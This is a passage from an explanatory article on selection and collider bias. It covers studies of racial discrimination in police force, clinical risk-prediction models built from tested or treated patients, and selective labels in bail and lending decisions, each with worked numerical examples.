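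Almost any value of ρ fits the stop records, so Knox and colleagues took their values from earlier research. One study implied that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32% of New York's stops of Black people. Another compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime. If 3% of stops of white people produced evidence but only 2% of otherwise similar stops of Black people did, at least a third of the stops of Black people would have to be extra. That study's data implied a minimum of 34%.

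| | Usual comparison | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | At least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | At least 13.0 |
| Share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians due to race | 10% | 39% |

Their *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the comparisons of Black and white civilians, which changes those estimates slightly.

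The 39% depends mainly on ρ. The formula counts all force in a discriminatory stop as discriminatory, so even if officers used force in the same share of minority and white stops, it would attribute a share ρ of the force against minority civilians to race. With a ρ of 10%, the New York data would give about 19%. The two estimates of ρ agree closely, but both come from New York stop records, so they could share errors. The corrected figures are therefore strong evidence that the usual comparison can miss a great deal of discrimination, but weaker evidence of exactly how much there is.

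### The comparison group for shootings

Fryer's Houston analysis resembles a case-control study. The cases are police shootings, and the controls are arrests in which officers might have had a legal justification for lethal force, such as arrests for assaulting an officer or for resisting or evading arrest. Officers decide whom to arrest on these charges, so race may affect who becomes a control. The estrogen studies had a similar problem when their controls were women whom doctors had examined for bleeding.

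Suppose officers shoot at 12 of 1,000 dangerous Black suspects and 10 of 1,000 equally dangerous white suspects. They also arrest 800 Black people and 200 white people for evading or resisting in minor confrontations, without shooting at any of them. The shooting rate is then 12 in 1,800 for Black suspects and 10 in 1,200 for white suspects, so officers seem 20% less likely to shoot at Black suspects.

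Fryer adjusted for the suspect's weapon and other features of the encounter, which could remove some of this bias. But 95% of people in the arrest sample carried no weapon, compared with 21% of those in the shootings, so the two groups differed greatly. The Houston result is weak evidence against discrimination in shootings, but the possible bias does not show that discrimination occurred. *Are Police Racially Biased in the Decision to Shoot?* describes the research findings as contradictory, with no consensus.

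Studying only shootings is worse. Knox and colleagues describe a 2019 study that inferred a lack of bias against minorities from the fact that most people killed in police shootings were white. That inference is valid only if police encounter minority and white civilians equally often.

### Discrimination after the first decision

Durlauf and Heckman (2020) also raised concerns about selection in a comment on Fryer's article, and Fryer (2020) responded. If the concern applied to every study of people selected through an earlier discriminatory decision, it would undermine much of the research on courts, lending and employment.

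Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that researchers can still answer a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads police reports and decides whether to charge the people officers have arrested. An arrest comes after the officer perceives the suspect's race but before the prosecutor does, so researchers can treat the arrest as part of the background to the charging decision. They can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had described a suspect of another race.

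Arrest records can answer this only if two conditions hold. The first, which Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if told the suspect was Black, or if told the suspect was white. The second, overlap, is that suspects of each race have some chance of appearing in every kind of case.

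Subset ignorability is plausible if the prosecutor sees only the report and the researchers have it too. The officer's suspicion may have influenced both the arrest and the report, but it can affect the prosecutor's decision only through the report, so adjusting for the report blocks that path. The condition would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers lacked, and such statements were more common in white suspects' cases.

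Studies of force satisfy these conditions less easily. A researcher who knew how threatening each person in the invented city looked could correctly compare the 24% and 20% rates. But there would be no overlap among slightly suspicious people, because officers stopped no white people in that group. In real stops, the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and acts on suspicions that may never be recorded. Gaebler and colleagues agree that discrimination in the use of force is hard to measure for this reason. Their argument supports many studies of later decisions by other people, but offers little support for the usual analysis of force.

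### Estimating the risk across all encounters

In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) accept that selection is a problem but question the focus on stopped people. They show that the effect among people who were stopped can have the opposite sign to the effect across all encounters.

Suppose police see 90,000 white civilians and 10,000 minority civilians. In each group, there are 6% whom police would stop only if they belonged to the minority and another 5% whom police would stop only if they were white. Police would stop no one else, and they use force in 10% of stops. If all 100,000 civilians belonged to the minority, police would use force 600 times, compared with 500 times if all were white, so belonging to the minority raises the risk of force. But the actual records contain 600 stops of minority civilians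 and 4,500 stops of white civilians, none of which would have happened if the person's race had been different. Among the people stopped, belonging to the minority led to 60 uses of force and being white led to 450, so the average effect of belonging to the minority is negative in this group. Knox and colleagues avoid this reversal by assuming that officers never stop white people whom they would let pass if they belonged to the minority.

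Zhao and colleagues propose estimating a risk ratio for all encounters:

**risk ratio across encounters = risk ratio among stops × (odds that a stopped person belongs to the minority / odds that an encountered person does).**

This requires outside data on the racial mix of encounters but not on their total number. In the first invented city, the risk ratio among stops is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The odds of belonging to the minority are 3 among stopped people and 1 among everyone officers see, so the risk ratio across all encounters is 0.6 × (3 / 1) = 1.8, which matches the table.

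In the New York data, the ratio comparing Black with white civilians rose from 1.29 among stops to 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues used a population survey to estimate the racial mix of the people police encounter. Other external data gave ratios as high as 32.3. None of these sources measures whom police actually encounter. If officers patrol mainly where Black people live, the odds that an encountered person is Black will be higher than in the population. If those odds were four times as high as in the survey, the estimate would fall from 13.6 to 3.4. The survey also covered a larger area than the city, and the analysis did not adjust for behavior. Zhao and colleagues call their external data crude approximations, but think it highly implausible that unmeasured differences could fully explain such large ratios.

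Knox and colleagues are skeptical of using population figures this way, because police often stop people who live elsewhere. They suggest taking a random sample of passing cars from highway cameras and matching the license plates to police records. Researchers would then know about drivers whom police saw but did not stop, and could observe most of what an officer could see before a stop, including the car's speed and condition.

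### Disagreements about facts and about the estimand

Camera data could settle some of the factual disagreements, at least for traffic stops. These include how many stops depend on race, what share of encounters involve minority civilians, and whether officers ever stop white people they would let pass if those people were not white. Researchers also disagree about whether the records are detailed enough to compare people in equivalent situations.

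Which quantity researchers should estimate depends on their question, and more data would not settle the choice. Suppose that in the first invented city, officers would have used force in 6% of stops of slightly suspicious white people, had they made any. Discrimination after the stop would then account for 40 uses of force against minority civilians, while discrimination in both stops and the use of force would account for 160. Both numbers are correct. The smaller would help a department that wants to know whether officers treat people equally once they have stopped them. The larger also counts people who experienced force only because their race led officers to stop them.

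Starting the analysis from encounters also excludes discrimination that occurs before them. Gaebler and colleagues observe that officers may be patrolling a neighborhood because of its racial composition, so discrimination can affect whom they encounter. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out decisions about where to send officers.

### Splitting the exposure in two

Mathur and Shpitser offer rules that separate these quantities when an exposure affects selection. The rules use a single-world intervention graph, which splits the exposure into the value X that a person actually had and the value x that a hypothetical intervention sets. Arrows into the exposure end at X, and arrows out of it start at x. No path can pass between X and x. Variables that the exposure affects become Y(x), the outcome if the exposure were set to x, and S(x), which equals 1 if the person would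 then be in the sample.

For the company that introduced flexible hours, the graph contains

program | x → staying(x) ← illness → sick days(x),

with another arrow from x to sick days(x). The bar marks the split.

Mathur and Shpitser compare three estimands:

- The effect in the population is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) for everyone.
- The effect in the observed sample is the same average for the people who were actually selected.
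- The net treatment difference is the average of Y(1) among those with S(1) = 1 minus the average of Y(0) among those with S(0) = 1. It includes changes in who is in the sample.

The rules depend on two separation conditions, where Z is any set of covariates that the exposure does not affect:

1. **Y(x) is independent of X given S(x) and Z.**
2. **Y(x) is independent of S(x) given Z.**

If the first condition holds, comparing exposed and unexposed people in the selected sample gives the net treatment difference. If the exposure also has no effect on selection, the comparison gives the effect in the observed sample as well. The second condition makes the net treatment difference equal to the effect in the population. When both conditions hold, the comparison gives all three estimands within levels of Z.

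In the company example, random assignment satisfies the first condition, because no path connects the program people actually had with sick days(x). The second condition fails because illness affects both staying and sick days. The comparison therefore gives the net treatment difference, not the program's effect. Adjusting for illness would satisfy both conditions, but none of the chronically ill employees stayed without the program, so the researchers could estimate the effect only for healthy employees.

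The police graph contains

race | x → stop(x) ← suspicion → force(x),

with arrows from both x and stop(x) to force(x). In the first invented city, the two groups behave alike, so the first condition holds. The three estimands are nevertheless very different.

| | Company: sick days per person | Police: percentage points of force |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the population | −1 | +1.6 |
| Effect in the observed sample | −1 | +5 |
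| Net treatment difference | +1.4 | −8 |

The last police figure comes from the usual comparison of stopped people. It correctly predicts that officers would use force in a smaller share of stops if everyone they saw belonged to the minority than if everyone were white. But the share would be smaller only because officers would make thousands of extra stops, so it is a poor measure of discrimination.

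Even a perfect record of suspicion would not satisfy the second condition, because the arrow from stop(x) to force(x) would remain. Police use no force on people they do not stop. This is why Knox and colleagues say that adding control variables cannot make the usual comparison give the effect of race among stopped people.

Mathur and Shpitser also consider a fourth estimand, the effect of the exposure if everyone were in the selected sample. For police, this is the effect of race on force if officers had to stop everybody. Researchers could estimate it from stop records if suspicion were recorded and there were enough overlap, because everyone is stopped under the intervention. Like the question Gaebler and colleagues ask about prosecutors, this estimand concerns only discrimination after the first decision.

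### Paths that start on the other side of the split

Selection can also create a path to the exposure that people actually had. Mathur and Shpitser give the example of a study of COVID-19 vaccination among people who chose to take a test:

vaccination ← caution → test ← contact with a case → infection.

Cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated and to take a test. Here the path ends at the actual vaccination, so the first condition fails among tested people. Adjusting for caution would give the effect of vaccination among them. Adjusting for contact would also give the effect in the population, because it satisfies both conditions.

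The informal rules from Lu's group can obscure the difference between these cases. The group attributed bias in the effect for the selected sample to a "back-door path" that opens when researchers condition on a collider. The vaccination path is a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the exposure. The company's path begins with an arrow out of the exposure, so someone who applied the rules literally would wrongly conclude that the comparison gives the program's effect on current staff.

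Mathur and Shpitser note that counting every non-causal path would fix this case. It would not fix exposure → outcome → selection, where the comparison can still be wrong for the people in the sample even though there is no collider. Their own conditions guarantee a correct answer but are not always necessary. In a case-control study, for example, the second condition fails but the odds ratio can still be recovered. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* covers such studies with an additional rule that splits the outcome instead of the exposure. In their 2025 commentary, Lu and colleagues called Mathur and Shpitser's work "particularly insightful" for its treatment of exposures that affect selection.

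## Clinical risk scores built from patients who were tested or treated

Many practical uses of data require only prediction, which means estimating an unknown outcome from what is already visible. For example, a hospital deciding which patients to scan for a disease wants to know who probably has it, whatever the reason. Measuring discrimination instead requires estimating an effect, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to someone of another race. A selected sample can mislead researchers about an effect and still support good predictions.

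In the hospital example, diseases A and B are unrelated in the population but associated among patients. B affects 17% of the patients with A and 55% of those without it. This doesn't show that A prevents B, and curing A would not cause B. But a model that uses the absence of A to predict B is well calibrated in this hospital, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. If the hospital scanned only the patients without A, it would scan 60% of its patients and find 83% of the cases of B.

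The association is real wherever the filter operates, so the model can use it without bias to make predictions inside the hospital. The model fails when someone uses it elsewhere. In the community, it would still give the 900,000 people without A a 55% risk of B, when their true risk is 10%, and would therefore predict about 493,000 cases instead of 90,000. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data people later use it on.

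### Colliders as predictors

A study estimating an effect should not adjust for a collider, but a collider can be an excellent predictor. Suppose estrogen has no effect on endometrial cancer, which 0.2% of women have. Bleeding occurs in 90% of women with cancer. Among women without cancer, it occurs in 20% of estrogen users and 4% of nonusers. Adjusting for bleeding would bias an estimate of estrogen's effect on cancer, but a doctor looking for cancer wants to know about bleeding. Once the doctor knows a woman is bleeding, her estrogen use is informative too. Cancer is present in 4.3% of the nonusers who bleed but only 0.9% of the users who bleed, because estrogen is another possible cause of the users' bleeding.

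The outcome's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model includes all of these, no other variable in the diagram adds information about the outcome. In the example, cancer's blanket consists of bleeding and estrogen. Disease A is in disease B's blanket because both cause admission, so A helps to predict B in the hospital. If the diagram has unmeasured common causes, the blanket can extend further. *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality* defines it as the outcome's neighbors plus every variable connected to the outcome by a path on which all the variables in between are colliders.

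Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, tested the idea on 100,000 artificial datasets, each with 25 variables and its own random diagram. In the 62,159 datasets where they could compare all their methods, logistic regression on the Markov blanket had an average calibration error of 1.96 percentage points, compared with 1.98 using all 24 candidate predictors and 2.21 using only the outcome's direct causes. The blanket's gain in accuracy over all the predictors was negligible, but it contained only about four variables on average. The conditions were ideal, since the researchers knew the true diagram and the simulated relationships suited logistic regression.

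The best predictors in one population may not be the most reliable in another. Piccininni and colleagues compare predicting Alzheimer's disease from a gene variant that helps to cause it with predicting it from high levels of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which the disease produces. Suppose that in two towns the disease affects 30% of people with the variant and 10% of people without it. If 10% of people in the first town and 50% in the second have the variant, the disease affects 12% of the first town and 20% of the second. A model that uses only the gene gives the right risks in both towns. Suppose also that tau is high in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. High tau then means a 55% chance of disease in the first town but 69% in the second, so a tau model from one town gives the wrong risks in the other.

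This is a reason to include causes in a model, but the model can include effects too. A model with both the gene and tau would be right in both towns, because the gene blocks the path from town to disease. Including causes doesn't protect a model against every kind of selection, though. A memory clinic that mostly admits people who already have dementia selects on the outcome, so even the gene model, if built from its patients, would give the wrong risks for the town.

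### Selection that depends only on the inputs

The recoverability theorem for P(y|x) applies unchanged to a classifier, a model that estimates which category a case belongs to, with X standing for all the model's inputs. If the inputs d-separate the outcome from selection, the risk for each combination of inputs is the same in the selected sample and the target population. Prediction requires no back-door condition, because it doesn't matter why the inputs are associated with the outcome. Adding an input can undo the d-separation if that input is a common effect of one cause of selection and one cause of the outcome, because conditioning on it can open a path between the two causes.

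Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, gave machine-learning researchers an early formal account of sample selection bias. Selection can depend on the inputs only, on the outcome only, on both, or on neither. Zadrozny considered selection that depends only on the inputs the most important case in practice, and advised developers to make this condition hold by giving the model every variable that affects selection. For instance, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects should include every factor doctors consider when deciding who gets the treatment, even factors that don't directly affect side effects.

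This kind of selection harms some algorithms more than others. Zadrozny trained several on a standard dataset after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample. For logistic regression, the harm from selection shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent among cases with the same outcome, made more errors as the biased sample grew. Zadrozny concluded that selection on the inputs does not affect methods that model P(y|x) directly, as logistic regression does, once they have enough data.

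That conclusion also holds only if the model can represent the true relationship. Suppose a disease affects 4% of people aged 50, 6% of those aged 60 and 14% of those aged 70, and the only input is age. The training sample is mostly young, and the target population is mostly old. A model that estimates a separate risk for each age can estimate all three risks correctly from either group. A straight line cannot fit all three, so it fits best at the ages that are common in the training data.

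| Age | True risk | Share of sample | Share of target population | Line, no weights | Line, full weights | Line, square roots of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 50% | 10% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 6% | 40% | 40% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 70 | 14% | 10% | 50% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 12.6% |

Without weights, the line understates the risk at age 70 by almost 3 percentage points, and half the target population is that age. A flexible model can also estimate this risk poorly if the sample is small. Of 100 patients in this sample, only 10 would be aged 70, and one or two of them would have the disease.

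### Importance weighting and its cost

The standard remedy is importance weighting, which weights each training example by the frequency of its inputs in the target population divided by their frequency in the sample. Here the weights are 0.2, 1 and 5. Shimodaira introduced the method in 2000 for models whose assumed form is wrong, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. "Covariate shift" means that the mix of inputs differs between the sample and the target population, but the risk for each combination of inputs is the same.

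Zadrozny wrote the weight as P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x), which is the inverse probability weight multiplied by a constant. Estimating it requires the inputs of the people left out, but not their outcomes. The weights also help evaluate a model, a use that Zadrozny considered more important than training. Even a model with the right risk at every age can have different average errors in the sample and the target population, because the disease affects 5.8% of the first and 9.8% of the second.

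As in UK Biobank, weighting reduces precision. By the usual formula, 1,000 patients with these weights provide about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Taking the square root of each weight raises the figure to 718 but corrects the line only partly. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise the weights to a range of powers between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). They average the resulting models instead of choosing a single one, and use the data to decide how much each should count.

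If the model has the right form, weighting is usually unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large set of such problems, the unweighted fit does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Developers with a flexible model and plenty of data for every kind of patient therefore have less reason to accept the extra variance that weighting adds.

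Weighting also assumes that the developers know what drove selection. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, address the case where developers have population data on some of the causes, such as age and income, but only averages and variances for the rest. They apply ordinary weights for the known causes, then multiply each patient's weight by a worst-case factor for the others to get an upper limit on the model's average error in the target population.

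In simulated selection from the All of Us health study, the limit was at least as high as the true error in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the estimate from ordinary weighting on the known causes alone. The more cautious method made the weights very uneven, so 100,000 records carried about as much information as 3,800 equally weighted ones. It also assumes that the known and suspected causes together account for all the selection, and Liu and colleagues warn that the limit can be too low when samples are small or some kinds of patient are missing.

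### Scores that require a test not everyone gets

A model's inputs can create a selected sample. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the chance that a patient with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure within two or five years. Its common version uses age, sex, a blood-based estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. Researchers can calculate the score only for patients who have had the urine test. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) cites a review of more than three million patients in 24 countries, in which 81% had their filtration monitored but only 47% had the urine test. In British primary care, fewer than 25% of patients had it within a year.

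Doctors often order the test because they are worried. Delord draws three diagrams, in all of which the unmeasured severity of the disease leads to kidney failure. They differ in what leads to the test:

- severity → urine test
- severity → poor filtration → urine test
- severity → poor filtration → urine test, with another arrow from severity to urine test

Delord describes the first two diagrams as ordinary selection bias and the third as collider bias, because in the third, poor filtration and severity both influence testing. The separation test instead groups the first diagram with the third. Both leave a path open between testing and kidney failure, because doctors respond to signs of severity that the score does not contain, such as symptoms or diabetes. In the second diagram, filtration blocks the only path, so a score that includes filtration still gives the right risks.

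Delord's follow-up, *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), agrees that selection through the model's own inputs does no harm, however strong it is. Its example is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Intensive care doctors test for it when they suspect failing circulation or sepsis. The diagram contains the path

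routine measurements → lactate test ← other signs ← severity → death,

and severity also affects the routine measurements and the lactate level.

Of 11,362 stays in intensive care, 5,752 included a lactate test in the first 24 hours. Among the tested patients, 78% were on a ventilator and 18.4% died in the hospital, compared with 44% and 10.3% of the untested patients. Delord fitted a model to the tested patients using only routine measurements, such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness, and applied it to the untested ones. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, about 2 percentage points too many (95% interval 0.75 to 3.17). The routine measurements accounted for about three quarters of the difference in mortality between the groups. Under the separation test, the remaining error would be expected if doctors also used signs missing from the model to decide whom to test, and ventilation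 did predict testing even among patients with similar routine measurements.

Researchers often deal with a missing test by imputation, which means filling in plausible values based on similar patients who have a result. That does not help here. Let x be the routine measurements, z the lactate level, y death, and S = 1 a completed test. Imputing z from the tested patients and then averaging the model's predictions gives

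**Σ P(y|x, z, S = 1) P(z|x, S = 1) = P(y|x, S = 1),**

which is the prediction of the model without lactate, fitted to the same tested patients. In the intensive care data, imputation overstated the risk by 2.00 points, compared with 1.95 for the model without lactate. The second recoverability theorem has almost the same formula but uses P(z|x) from the target population. Testing a random sample of patients would supply it.

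Even that would be enough only if lactate and the routine measurements together accounted for everything that links testing to death. They did not in Delord's simulations, and knowing every patient's true test result removed only about half of a 5-point error. When outcomes and routine measurements are available for everyone, a simpler solution is to fit a model without the test to all patients and use it for untested patients. If doctors prefer the fuller score with imputed values, Delord recommends recalibrating it separately for tested and untested patients. Neither paper estimates the size of the error for the kidney score.

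### Referring unfamiliar patients to a doctor

Another option is to withhold predictions for the kinds of patient a study left out. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, train one neural network to predict a patient's risk and another to classify whether the patient resembles those in the study. The system refers patients who don't to a clinician. They also train a single network to do both tasks, which helps when data are scarce. Both versions need the characteristics of the excluded patients, but not their outcomes.

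They tested these systems on artificial data and on two real datasets, a diabetes survey and Mexican COVID-19 records, from which they deliberately removed patients. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Three established methods of correcting for selection did worse on the kinds of patient the study had excluded, by an average of 5 to 8% in the COVID-19 data and 15 to 33% in the diabetes data. Some corrections did worse overall than no correction. Chauhan and colleagues point out that selection does little harm when the model would classify the excluded patients correctly anyway.

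Their own systems scored best overall, but the comparison is uneven because they scored their systems only on the patients those systems accepted, and the established methods on all patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of familiar patients, who make up 80% of the total, and for 60% of unfamiliar patients. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If it stops making predictions for unfamiliar patients, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though its predictions for familiar patients are the same as before.

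The artificial data are also an extreme case. The equation that determines selection creates a simple rule that is right for every selected patient and wrong for every excluded one, and real exclusions rarely do this. A model can learn the rule perfectly, which helps explain why the established methods were nearly perfect on selected patients and close to guessing on the rest.

The experiments show that a model can be much less reliable for people missing from its training data, but they don't show that the new systems predict better. Referring a patient to a clinician may still be safer if the clinician has time to see them. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the patients who get no prediction may belong to groups that already receive worse care.

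### COVID-19 models and where to use them

The review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* examined 66 COVID-19 models from the first months of the pandemic. All reported good or excellent performance, but the reviewers judged every one to be at high risk of bias, partly because of how the studies chose their participants.

Some studies left out patients who were still ill when the study ended. Suppose that of 100 patients, 10 have died, 30 have recovered and 60 are still in the hospital. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%. If five of those 60 later die, the true rate is 15%. Adding more inputs to the model would not reliably fix this, because whether a patient is left out depends on the course of the illness, which the model is meant to predict.

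A model can also be accurate for hospital patients but not for other people with the same disease. About 15% of people with COVID-19 needed hospital care, according to *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*. If 20% of those patients die and nobody else does, the risk of death across all cases is 3%. A ward doctor can use a model trained on inpatients, but a family doctor who used it for a patient with a new positive test would greatly overestimate that risk. Griffith and colleagues warn that collider bias threatens prediction as well as causal research when researchers build models for the general population from selected samples.

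Recruitment can make a diagnostic model look better than it is. Suppose researchers train a model to detect COVID-19 from audio recordings. They recruit infected participants through a testing program that mostly attracts people with symptoms, so 80% of them have a cough. They recruit uninfected participants through a random survey, and 5% of them have a cough. A model that detects only coughing will classify 80% of the infected and 95% of the uninfected correctly. In a clinic where every patient has a cough, it would label everyone infected. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* that real classifiers of this kind had no advantage over asking people about their symptoms.

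### When a good prediction misguides treatment

Even a model that is accurate for its intended population can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one hypothetical woman who takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk but is not included in the model, so the lower prediction is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

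A helpful drug could produce these predictions. Suppose 180 women have the same values for every predictor in the model, and half of them take the drug, which lowers the risk of each woman who takes it by a quarter.

| | Takes the drug | Does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a history of high blood pressure | 80 | 30 |
| Their risk | 12% | 16% |
| Women without such a history | 10 | 60 |
| Their risk | 3% | 4% |
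| Average risk, which the model predicts | 11% | 8% |
| Average risk if all 180 women did the same | 8.5% | 11.3% |

Each prediction is correct for the women who made that choice. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the last row, P(y|do(t), x), which is the risk for patients with inputs x if they all received treatment t. Van Geloven and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". Like an effect estimate, it requires either a randomized trial or enough information to remove confounding and selection bias.

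Fitting the model only to women who do not take the drug would still give 8%. Researchers nevertheless often restrict their data by treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Doctors cannot use such a model to predict how a patient would do without the machine.

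Leaving treatment out of the model creates a different danger. In a well-known case, researchers predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia to identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict 5%, but if a hospital sent these patients home because of that prediction, five times as many would die.

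The same mistake can affect policy. Van Geloven and colleagues recount that French policymakers at first took the lower risk for current smokers in OpenSAFELY's adjusted model to mean that smoking was protective, and nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people. The model's developers had warned against interpreting it causally.

The problem can grow once doctors start to act on a score. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for statins that people began taking during the study, so some patients may have a low score because similar people in the study received treatment. If doctors withhold statins from these patients because of the score, they change the pattern of care that made the prediction accurate. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend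 testing such models in randomized trials that compare patients' health between hospitals that use the model and those that do not.

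## Bail and loan decisions: outcomes seen only for those approved

Statins changed the outcomes that QRISK3's developers recorded. In bail and lending, an earlier decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. A court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if a judge releases that person, and a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes labels, and Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named data of this kind selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

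If developers had everything the judge knew, selection would depend only on the model's inputs and would do little harm. But judges also see how a defendant behaves in court, which the files may not mention. The diagram contains the path

criminal record → release ← agitation → failure to appear,

with another arrow from criminal record to failure to appear. A model that uses the criminal record leaves the path through agitation open, so the true risk is not recoverable from the people released.

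Take 1,000 defendants with identical records, half of them agitated. Judges release 20% of the agitated defendants and 80% of the calm ones.

| | Defendants | Risk of failing to appear | Released | Failures among the released | Jailed | Would have failed if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated | 500 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 400 | 240 |
| Calm | 500 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.40 | 500 | 140 | 500 | 260 |

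The released defendants have a risk of 0.28, and the jailed ones would have had a risk of 0.52. A model trained on a million released defendants like these would estimate 0.28 very precisely, but the true risk for all defendants with this record is 0.40. The error comes from the judges' skill, because if they had ignored agitation, the released defendants would have been typical of everyone with the same record.

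### Why test data miss the error

Developers normally check a model on cases they kept out of the training data, but here those cases also include only people who were approved. Developers who trust this test will choose a model that predicts 0.28, which matches the test data almost perfectly, over one that predicts the correct 0.40, which looks 12 points too high.

Medical researchers have long called this verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that establishes whether they have a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, traces the idea to 1983. In lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of the models' accuracy and fairness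 for all applicants.

Even an unbiased accuracy score would not show whether a model can improve decisions, because that also depends on how good the existing decisions are. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict failure to appear, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The model's AUC among released defendants was 0.707. A model with a much lower AUC could still help judges who released people at random, but even one with a much higher AUC could not help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

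### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses only recorded outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 fail to appear. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 800, and 150 fail to appear. The researchers use the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and remove the riskiest 100. If 50 of those 100 failed to appear, then 130 of the remaining 800 did, 20 fewer than under the stricter judge.

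This works because the model jails only people whom a judge released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry at a company that made very small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when the model rejected someone a loan officer had approved, but there was no such record when the model approved someone the officer had rejected.

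Kleinberg and colleagues divided New York's judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The table compares two ways of releasing a smaller share.

| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, jailing as many people as those judges | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Model, matching those judges' result | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

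The comparison is valid only if lenient and strict judges hear similar cases. New York does not formally assign judges at random, but which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no sign that lenient judges saw different kinds of defendants than strict judges did.

It also requires lenient judges to be no better than the others at using information missing from the files. Otherwise their judgment would account for part of the 20.1%, because the model started from a group they had already screened. To check this, the researchers trained a model on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter ones. The predictions matched the outcomes well, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

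Contraction cannot show what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. In New York, those judges jailed 17.1% of defendants.

### Releasing people whom judges jailed

A court that followed the model completely would jail some people whom judges now release, and release some who are now jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 42% without more failures to appear. To make these estimates, they had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files.

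In the invented example, this method would give the jailed defendants a risk of 0.28 instead of 0.52. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos. If judges jail every young defendant who has a gang tattoo, because they know the tattoos signal high risk, the data on young people will describe only those without tattoos. A model that recommended releasing all young defendants would then look much safer than it was.

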